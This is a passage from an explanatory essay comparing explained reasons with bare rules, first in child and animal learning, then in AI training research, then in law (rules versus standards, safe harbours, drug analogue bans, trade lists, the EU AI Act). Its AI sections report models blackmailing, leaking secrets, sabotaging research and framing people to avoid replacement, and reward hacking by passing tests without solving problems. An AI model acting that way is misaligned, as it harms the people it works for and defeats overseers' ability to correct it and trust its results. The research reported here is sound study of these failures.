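These studies were small, and there seems to be no large modern replication. The effect may also depend on age. Intropsych's *psychological reactance* describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen in which an adult told children, without explanation, that they could play with every toy "except that one". Preschoolers then liked the forbidden toy less, but fourth graders liked it more. In 2024, researchers in 39 laboratories repeated the best-known test of dissonance theory, in which adults write an essay against their own opinion. Contrary to the theory's prediction, people who felt free to refuse did not change their opinions more than people who had little choice.

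In all these experiments the child had to supply the reason, but in work Ross Parke published in 1969, an adult supplied it. Boys heard a buzzer when they reached for certain toys, and Parke later observed whether they touched those toys when alone. With almost no explanation, a loud buzzer worked better than a soft one, and a buzzer at the start of the reach worked better than one after the boy had picked up the toy. Boys who were also given a reason, such as that the toy might break, touched the toys less, and the loudness and timing mattered much less. So an explanation can make up for a badly timed punishment. Timing may be so critical in dog training because dogs can't understand such an explanation.

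### One choice, several reasons

An example, like a ban, doesn't reveal the reason behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and got two replies, both polite requests for clarification. A human judge preferred the longer one. A model trained on that choice might learn that people like detail, but the judge had written that the shorter reply sounded snarky and dismissive. Bell and colleagues used such written reasons, together with people's general statements of values, to draw up principles for a model. People preferred these principles to ones inferred from the choices alone, although models trained on the two sets of principles got similar benchmark scores.

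In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for a set of preferences before fine-tuning them on examples. They wrote two specifications of how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on a large set of invented documents discussing a different specification, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability explanation tended to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the copy trained on the American explanation took more pro-American political positions.

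Documents praising America might make a model more pro-American even if it never learned about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore measured the extra effect of combining the two lessons. If $T$ is the strength of a value, this is

$$T(\text{documents + cheese}) - T(\text{cheese}) - T(\text{documents}) + T(\text{neither})$$

A positive result means the cheese conversations strengthened the value more in a model that had read the reason. Across six models and two values, seven of the twelve results were positive, one only marginally, and five were not significant. With Llama, the effect appeared for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and ran each condition once, so their results don't refute the original experiment, but the effect is less dependable than that experiment suggested.

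The method had a larger effect on a serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In tests of this, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets. Li and colleagues wrote a specification explaining why a model should not cling to its own survival. Training on documents about the specification and then on example conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%. The documents also reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given level of misconduct by a factor of 10 to 60. That comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents, and Qwen3-32B did about as well without them when given enough examples with reasoning.

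### Examples that explain themselves

Developers can also put the reasons into the examples. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

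| What the examples showed | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| The model passes up a chance to do harm | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user on the user's own dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 examples of restraint, in situations much like the tests, removed only a third of the misconduct. These examples resemble the brother who silently walks past the chicken. To get the reasoning in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to consider its ethical obligations, while it wrote the examples, and deleted those instructions before training. The model did the right thing in every example in both sets, and the gap in results remained when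 the sets were the same size.

The advice examples did as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times larger, even though the model in them faced no temptation and took no action. Their subject alone does not explain this, because misconduct was 19% without the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles better. The rewriting probably improved other things about the answers besides the reasons, so the reasons may not account for the whole gain.

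The gains also generalised to different degrees. Training on temptations lowered misconduct in similar tests but not on a broader automated audit, in which another model probes for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on the advice examples produced the best overall score on an older version of that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Training a model on situations like those in a test can therefore remove the misbehaviour that the test detects and make the remaining problem harder to find.

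Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the company's principles and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

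### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking is cheating by exploiting a flaw in the way a program checks a model's work, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied Anthropic models that learned to cheat this way and then misbehaved in other situations, a form of emergent misalignment. The misbehaviour spread more widely when the training prompt forbade cheating than when the prompt allowed it. Models that were allowed to cheat did so just as readily, but their other behaviour stayed mostly good.

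Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect of permission in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only cheating could succeed. Without permission, the models that learned to cheat became more willing to deceive and to help with misuse. With a prompt that called cheating "helpful, aligned behavior in this case", they cheated about as much but scored much like models that had never learned to cheat. This experiment had no condition that forbade cheating.

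The arithmetic used for the forbidden toy also suggests why permission matters. Suppose that 5% of the characters a model could adopt are rule-breakers, who cheat 90% of the time whatever the prompt says. The other 95% follow instructions, and cheat 90% of the time when the prompt allows it but only 10% when the prompt forbids it. If training rewards one act of cheating that the prompt allowed, the share of rule-breakers stays at 5%, because both kinds of character were equally likely to cheat. If the prompt forbade it, the share rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%.

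In both cases, a strong outside reason for an act makes the act weaker evidence about whoever performs it. The severe threat accounted for the child's good behaviour, and permission accounted for the model's bad behaviour. A teacher would therefore want learners to have little outside pressure when they behave well and a good excuse when they behave badly. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that well-behaved examples reduced misconduct more when they came after an instruction to be ruthless.

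The comparison has limits. A child may think about why she left the toy alone, whereas training adjusts a model in whatever way makes the rewarded answer more likely. The "characters" are only a convenient description. The child also kept the rule, while the model went on cheating, and permission does nothing to discourage cheating in the setting where the model learned it.

Asking a model to cheat during training can make it cheat less when the request is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions that cheated, adding to each problem an instruction to write code that would pass only the given test. When tested without that instruction, these models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions with an ordinary prompt. The method also reduced flattery, rude replies and reliance on a misleading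 clue in restaurant reviews. Instructions that already drew out the bad behaviour before training generally worked best, presumably because training then had less to change. But small differences in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

Other results are less encouraging. When Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models, the prompt that asked for cheating led to the most misconduct on average. Most rates were low and the uncertainty was large, so they drew no firm conclusion. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained with this kind of prompt can still misbehave when given some harmless instructions, much as the rats' punished behaviour returned in another box.

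### Knowing a reason without acting on it

A prompt gives the reason at the moment of the act. Teaching the reason once, in advance, would be more useful. Jose and Stastny tried this by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. The model came to approve of cheating and defended that view in debate. Yet when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, mostly on one test.

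Documents did work when they linked cheating to something new. After reading that cheaters judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat also began to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create an association more easily than they can break one the model already has, in this case between cheating and bad character. A child who has always heard that cheats are bad people might be equally hard to persuade otherwise with written material.

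Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's statements and its behaviour. They trained models to assign crews to ships in an invented world, first on 190 million tokens of text about either a fair-allocation charter or maximising profit, then on 8,192 examples that fitted both motives equally well. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter text followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter lowered that rate to 13%, although the model could still describe the charter and its answers still expressed a preference for rules over profit.

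Their charter also had two clauses that the examples never demonstrated. Documents about these clauses raised how often one model followed them from 19% to 53%, and another from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. Explanations and demonstrations therefore seem to have different effects, and a model given only explanations may not be able to apply them.

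In tests with the company email agent, Baines and colleagues confirmed the large benefit for Qwen2.5-32B. The explanations still offered some protection when 2% of the examples contradicted the specification. Misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had read the documents, compared with 65% in one that had not. When 20% of the examples contradicted the specification, the first model returned to its original rate of 67%.

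In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that documents had little lasting effect. One model read 230,000 documents that showed AIs choosing well and explained why they avoided the alternative. After training in reasoning, it did no better on realistic agent tasks than a model that had read none. Anthropic got a different result, but the two companies' training also differed. OpenAI used only one kind of document and left out safety training, which in Anthropic's experiments came after the documents and seemed to build on them.

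### Rules or judgment

These experiments bear on a dispute about how to write instructions for AI systems. Some people favour explicit rules because it is possible to check whether a model has followed them and because clever arguments are less likely to undermine them. Others reply that no list of rules is complete and that a model that understands a rule's purpose can extend it to new cases. They also worry that a model that obeys an unexplained rule might learn that it should care more about rules than about the people they protect.

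Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added more detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct. Reasons did better against one failure, in which a model misuses a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results count against the fear that explanations mainly give a model material for excuses, but they also show that more detailed rules are a reasonable alternative when the reasons are hard to state.

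Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance for their models has become more similar. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. OpenAI, which had relied more on explicit rules, reorganised its guidance around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It dropped many detailed instructions about style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. It also kept firm boundaries and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

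Much of the evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, whose staff contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, *Model Spec Midtraining*, *Inoculation Prompting* and the original work on cheating. The company knows its own models best, but it also chose the tests and had already adopted the approach. Outside researchers have confirmed some of the effects and found others to be weak or easily reversed. Explanations are also not the only way to get broad improvements. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, behaviour also improved in areas outside the training and held up under adversarial pressure.

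## Forbidden lists, permitted lists and general standards in law

Lawmakers have argued about rules and judgment for far longer than AI developers have. A statute has to guide people its drafters will never meet, in situations nobody foresaw. Citizens, police officers and judges work out whether a new act is lawful from a few sentences and perhaps some past decisions.

### Four ways to keep a park quiet

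In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Suppose a town council wants a safe, quiet park and writes its rule before anyone has seen an electric scooter.

| Design | Example | May the scooter come in? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | No cars, lorries or motorcycles | Yes, unless a court stretches "motorcycle" |
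| Permitted list | Only walkers, prams, wheelchairs and bicycles | No, unless a court stretches "bicycle" |
| General standard | Nothing that endangers or disturbs other visitors | It depends on the rider and on the judge |
| Precedents | A court fined a moped rider and acquitted a cyclist | It depends which of the two the scooter resembles more |

Precedents are the closest of these to learning from labelled examples. A moped differs from a bicycle in speed, noise and weight, so the verdicts alone don't show which difference mattered. But judges usually publish their reasons. If the court wrote that the moped was too fast to stop for a child, a scooter no faster than a jogger is probably allowed.

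### What it costs to write a rule

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic comparison of these designs, separates rules from standards by timing. Under a rule, lawmakers decide what is lawful before people act, while under a standard, a court decides afterwards. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

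A rule normally costs more to write, because someone has to study roads and accidents in advance. A standard costs more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would call excessive, and the court then has to decide. If the rule costs an extra $F$ to write and saves $s$ each time someone applies it, it is cheaper overall once the number of uses $n$ is large enough:

$$n > \frac{F}{s}$$

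If the rule costs 100,000 dollars more to write and saves 50 dollars per case, it pays for itself after 2,000 cases. That takes about five weeks with 20,000 cases a year, and 100 years with 20 cases a year. The rule may also improve behaviour, since people are more likely to follow a law whose meaning they can look up. If it prevents one 10,000-dollar accident per 100 cases, it saves another 100 dollars per case and pays for itself after about 667 cases.

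Precedents can reverse the result. Suppose that after 500 cases the courts have settled most questions about how a standard applies, so that later cases cost no more than they would under a rule. Applying the standard has then cost only 25,000 dollars more than applying a rule would have, so the 100,000-dollar rule never saves enough to cover its cost.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when its content is decided as separate choices. Critics often call rules crude because, for example, a speed limit of 55 catches a careful driver on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 50 in fog. But a rule can set a lower limit for fog, and a court applying a standard can ignore the weather. Comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard therefore varies both detail and timing.

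Standards have another drawback when courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from useful activity. For example, if a harmless product would earn a firm 10,000 dollars but carries a 5% risk of a mistaken 300,000-dollar judgment, the firm will not sell it, because the expected judgment of 15,000 dollars exceeds the earnings. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that regulators should sometimes set safety requirements in advance and protect firms that meet them from lawsuits.

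The break-even calculation assumes that the number of cases is fixed and that the rule keeps its value. But some people want to do the harmful thing anyway, and they can see exactly where a precise rule stops applying. If they find a way around it after 300 cases, the rule has saved 15,000 dollars and the legislature has to pay for another one. Standards are harder to get around, but people can exploit them too, for instance by exaggerating to a court how much a precaution would have cost.

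### Clearly safe and clearly unlawful

Lawmakers can also attach a partial list to a standard. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) examines two kinds. A safe harbour lists conduct that certainly complies with the standard, and a sure shipwreck lists conduct that certainly violates it. The standard still governs all other conduct.

These lists affect behaviour differently, which *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), a short comment on the article, illustrates with coffee that lobbyists buy for officials. Suppose the standard forbids "excessive hospitality", the fine is 1,600 dollars, and the chance of a fine for spending $x$ dollars is $(x/40)^2$, up to a maximum of 40 dollars. If each dollar of hospitality is worth $v$ dollars to a lobbyist, the lobbyist's average gain is

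$$v x - 1600\left(\frac{x}{40}\right)^2 = v x - x^2$$

This is highest at $x = v/2$. Three lobbyists with values of 12, 28 and 50 therefore spend 6, 14 and 25 dollars. The table shows what they would spend if the law added a safe harbour up to 10 dollars, or a sure shipwreck above 20:

| Standard alone | With the safe harbour | With the sure shipwreck |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 |
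| 25 | 25 | 20 |

The safe harbour draws people to its limit from both sides. It leads the most cautious lobbyist to spend more but doesn't affect the keenest one, who still finds the risk worthwhile. The sure shipwreck moves only the person who was beyond its limit, and only as far as that limit. A lawmaker worried mainly about extreme cases would do better with the sure shipwreck here, while one who wants most people to behave alike would prefer the safe harbour.

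People cluster at the edges of legal categories. From 1747, England taxed every window in houses with ten or more, and the rate went up at 15 and at 20. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab (2015) found that unusually many houses in surviving tax records had exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows.

A safe harbour can also make people avoid lawful conduct outside it. Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that this is especially likely when an employer, school or other intermediary applies the law to somebody else. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) gives the example of the Texas Education Agency, which told school districts in 2004 that it would not flag them for an audit if at most 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency had not forbidden a higher share, but administrators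 wanted to avoid an audit, and some children may have gone without help as a result. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

Similarly, American employers who check new staff in the government's E-Verify database face no penalty if a worker later turns out to be ineligible. Some may then refuse anyone the database doesn't confirm, including people whose names are misspelled, although the law lets workers prove their status in other ways. These intermediaries treat a list of safe cases as complete, much as people who read which barns the mice could visit assumed the other barn was off limits.

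Judges and agencies, rather than the legislature, often draw the line between safe and unsafe conduct. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, notes that the US Congress almost never labels a provision a safe harbour, although the term is common in court decisions, and describes how judges and agencies find and develop safe harbours.

### Acts the law does not mention

Most legal systems let private citizens do anything the law does not forbid, a principle stated in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. Officials, by contrast, usually need legal authority for what they do, because they can do more harm than citizens by exploiting gaps in the law.

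An English case in 1979 tested whether the police need legal permission to act or may do anything the law does not forbid. James Malone, an antique dealer accused of handling stolen goods, objected that the police had tapped his telephone without a statute allowing it. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled that the tapping was lawful because no law forbade it. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Malone's favour, because the state may intrude on private life only under a sufficiently clear law. Parliament passed a law on telephone tapping the next year.

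Criminal law also requires fair notice, meaning that people must be able to find out beforehand which acts are crimes. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had been convicted of arranging for a stolen aeroplane to be flown across state lines. The statute covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Read literally, that includes an aeroplane, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the court that the wording would make ordinary people think of things that move on land. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945.

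Judges also use maxims to decide how far a list extends. Under *expressio unius*, naming some things implies that the law leaves out the rest. Under *ejusdem generis*, general words at the end of a list extend it only to things of the same kind as those named before them. This second maxim resembles the size principle, by which a learner prefers the smallest category that contains all the examples.

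Judges can disagree about what that category is. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from inspectors. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Four justices read the list as covering only things that store information, and a fifth reached the same result for slightly different reasons. The other four replied that a fish is a tangible object. In 1950, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had already paired many such maxims with others that supported the opposite conclusion. Judges can use the maxims to justify a decision, but it is hard to predict a decision from them.

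The reliability of *expressio unius*, like that of inferences from a teacher's silence, depends on how thorough the list is. If an item had not been invented when the list was written, its absence is hardly evidence that the drafters meant to exclude it.

### Banning drugs one at a time

Synthetic drugs are an unusually hard test of these designs because chemists can deliberately create new substances. Under a law that lists banned substances one by one, a court can convict someone for selling a listed molecule but not for selling a slightly different, unlisted one that has the same effect. The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), reports that 50 new psychoactive substances appeared in Europe for the first time in 2025, about one a week, and that it now monitors 1,050.

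Suppose a seller spends 50,000 euros developing a new variant, which earns 10,000 euros a week until parliament bans it. The seller makes a profit if the ban takes more than five weeks to pass. If parliament needs a year, the profit is 470,000 euros. A ban on a whole chemical family might raise the development cost to 300,000 euros, because the seller needs a different kind of molecule, but developing one is still profitable if the next ban takes more than 30 weeks.

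Bans on whole families of chemicals can also miss close variants. In April 2010 the United Kingdom banned the stimulant mephedrone and many similar chemicals. Sellers soon advertised naphyrone, a related stimulant that fell just outside the definition, and the government banned it in July.

China tried the same approach with fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. It had listed 25 variants individually, but from May 2019 it controlled every substance that differs from fentanyl in specified ways. American officials reported that direct shipments of fentanyl from China then fell sharply, and new fentanyl variants became rare in Europe. So the ban seems to have worked on the substances it covered. But Chinese suppliers sold more of the ingredients to Mexican groups, which made the fentanyl, and American overdose deaths kept rising for several years. Sellers also turned to nitazenes, opioids with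 a different structure, which China banned as a class in 2025. According to EUDA (2026), drug producers still evade controls through a "reactive replacement strategy", which includes switching ingredients.

The United States added a general standard in 1986 with the Analogue Act, which lets courts treat a substance as illegal if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a strictly controlled drug and the seller intends people to consume it. This closes many gaps without a new law, but chemists disagree about what counts as similar. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the act too vague to apply to one drug, alpha-ethyltryptamine, because even experts could not agree whether it qualified. The United States later banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, temporarily in 2018 and permanently in 2025.

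### Banning everything with exceptions

In May 2016 the United Kingdom reversed the presumption that a new drug is legal to sell unless a list bans it. Its Psychoactive Substances Act forbids people to make, supply or sell for consumption any substance that can affect the mind, unless the substance is exempt. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already banned under the older Misuse of Drugs Act.

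The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the situation before and after the change:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| End open sales | 332 retailers stopped selling, but street dealers became the main source for many users |
| Stop new variants from replacing banned ones | New substances continued to appear |
| Reduce use | Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24, but not significantly among under-16s, and it stayed high or rose in prisons |
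| Reduce harm | Enquiries to the poisons service fell, although the decline had begun earlier; deaths fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland |

The Home Office's review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. The drug-reform group Transform read the same review as an admission of extensive failure (*Psychoactive substances act*, 2018). The evidence best supports a middle view, that the ban removed a legal trade that had depended on gaps in the list but did much less to reduce use among people who already had an illegal supplier.

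It is also hard to tell how much of the change the Act caused. It applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. The government also moved many synthetic cannabinoids to the older law in December 2016. But the Home Office found that the fall in adult use did not seem to reflect a general decline in drug use or a new reluctance to admit it in surveys. Synthetic cannabinoids became stronger after the ban, but they were becoming stronger in other countries too.

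New drugs continue to appear, and sellers still gain something by offering those that only the 2016 Act covers, because the older law has harsher penalties. New variants may also be meant to evade lists in other countries, and one country's blanket ban can't remove that incentive.

The review found no evidence that the ban had harmed any exempt trade, and the government had not needed to change the exemptions, even though a ban this wide could easily have caught harmless products. That may be because few accepted products affect the mind, so lawmakers could list them. Listing everything a person may do in a kitchen would be far harder.

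Courts still had to decide what the Act covered. Some defendants argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was exempt as a medicine, and others disputed that it or synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive, but the courts rejected all these arguments. The Act does not punish possession for personal use outside prison, which the Beckley Foundation's *A Response to the Government Review* (2018) calls a mixed blessing. In 2023 the government also added nitrous oxide to the older list, which made it a crime to possess the gas for its effects.

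### Open and closed lists in trade

Governments use similar designs to limit their own powers. In trade agreements, a *positive list* names the service industries a country agrees to open to foreign firms, and the rest can stay closed. With a *negative list*, the country opens everything except the industries it names. The World Trade Organization's services agreement of 1995 mostly uses positive lists, although a country can list exceptions within an industry it opens. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 used negative lists.

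Two countries could write the same commitments as a negative list or a positive list if they knew every service that would ever exist. A negative list automatically opens services that nobody has invented yet, so cautious governments add broad exceptions for future measures. A positive list leaves out new services unless they fit an existing entry.

Even a permitted list can allow more than its authors intended. The United States had agreed to open "other recreational services (except sporting)". Antigua, home to many online betting firms, argued that this included gambling. The American government said it had never meant to open gambling, but in 2005 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled for Antigua on this point. In 2009 they decided that China's 2001 commitment on distributing sound recordings included selling music over the internet. In both cases the wording bound a government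 to something it said it had not agreed to. This resembles odd generalization, except that here the unintended reading was binding on the government that had made the commitment.

### The banned practices in Europe's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is a list of forbidden practices. It began with eight, including social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. These eight bans took effect in February 2025. Other parts of the Act and other laws may still restrict practices that are not on the list.

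The list soon proved incomplete. In 2026, users of the chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then added two prohibited practices, bringing the total to ten. One ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

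The new entries add a general standard to a forbidden list. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. The ban also covers a system that merely could produce it, if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's introductory text ties adequacy partly to the state of the art, so the duty can become stricter as safeguards improve, without a new law. But a small developer may not know beforehand whether its filters are good enough.

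The introductory text also describes cases close to the boundary. Adding a heading to an existing intimate image or changing its contrast does not count as manipulating it, while increasing how much of the body it shows does. The ban does not apply to cartoonish pictures or to virtual clothes fitting that leaves intimate parts covered. These near misses should help companies avoid blocking harmless uses. Users of a system break the ban only if they intend to produce the forbidden material.

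Authorities may not enforce the ban evenly. A week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported. The same regulation postponed the Act's detailed duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Where law differs from teaching one learner

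The British drug figures do not measure learning, because a student who stops buying synthetic cannabis when the shop closes may have learned nothing about the rule or the drug. An experimenter can test whether a rat has learned to avoid a lever by switching off the shocks and seeing whether it still does so. Nobody has run the equivalent test in Britain, which would be to reopen the shops and see whether customers return.

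People who exploit gaps in a law have often learned it very well. The sellers of naphyrone knew which molecules the government had banned, and this made their business possible. Language models that cheat on programming tests are a closer match to these sellers than a dog that steals from the table when its owner leaves, because the dog has not found a gap in a definition.

Statutes also rely on readers who already know the language and most of their society's norms, and who can ask a lawyer about the rest. A ban on "excessive speed" would teach little to someone who had never seen a road. A legislature has to write one text for millions of people and may need years to correct it, whereas a parent can reword a rule soon after seeing a child misunderstand it.

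The legal requirement of fair notice has no real counterpart in training. A developer can penalise a model for an answer that no instruction mentioned, and this may teach it quickly. Jailing someone for an act that no law had forbidden might teach everyone else just as quickly, but it would be unjust to that person.
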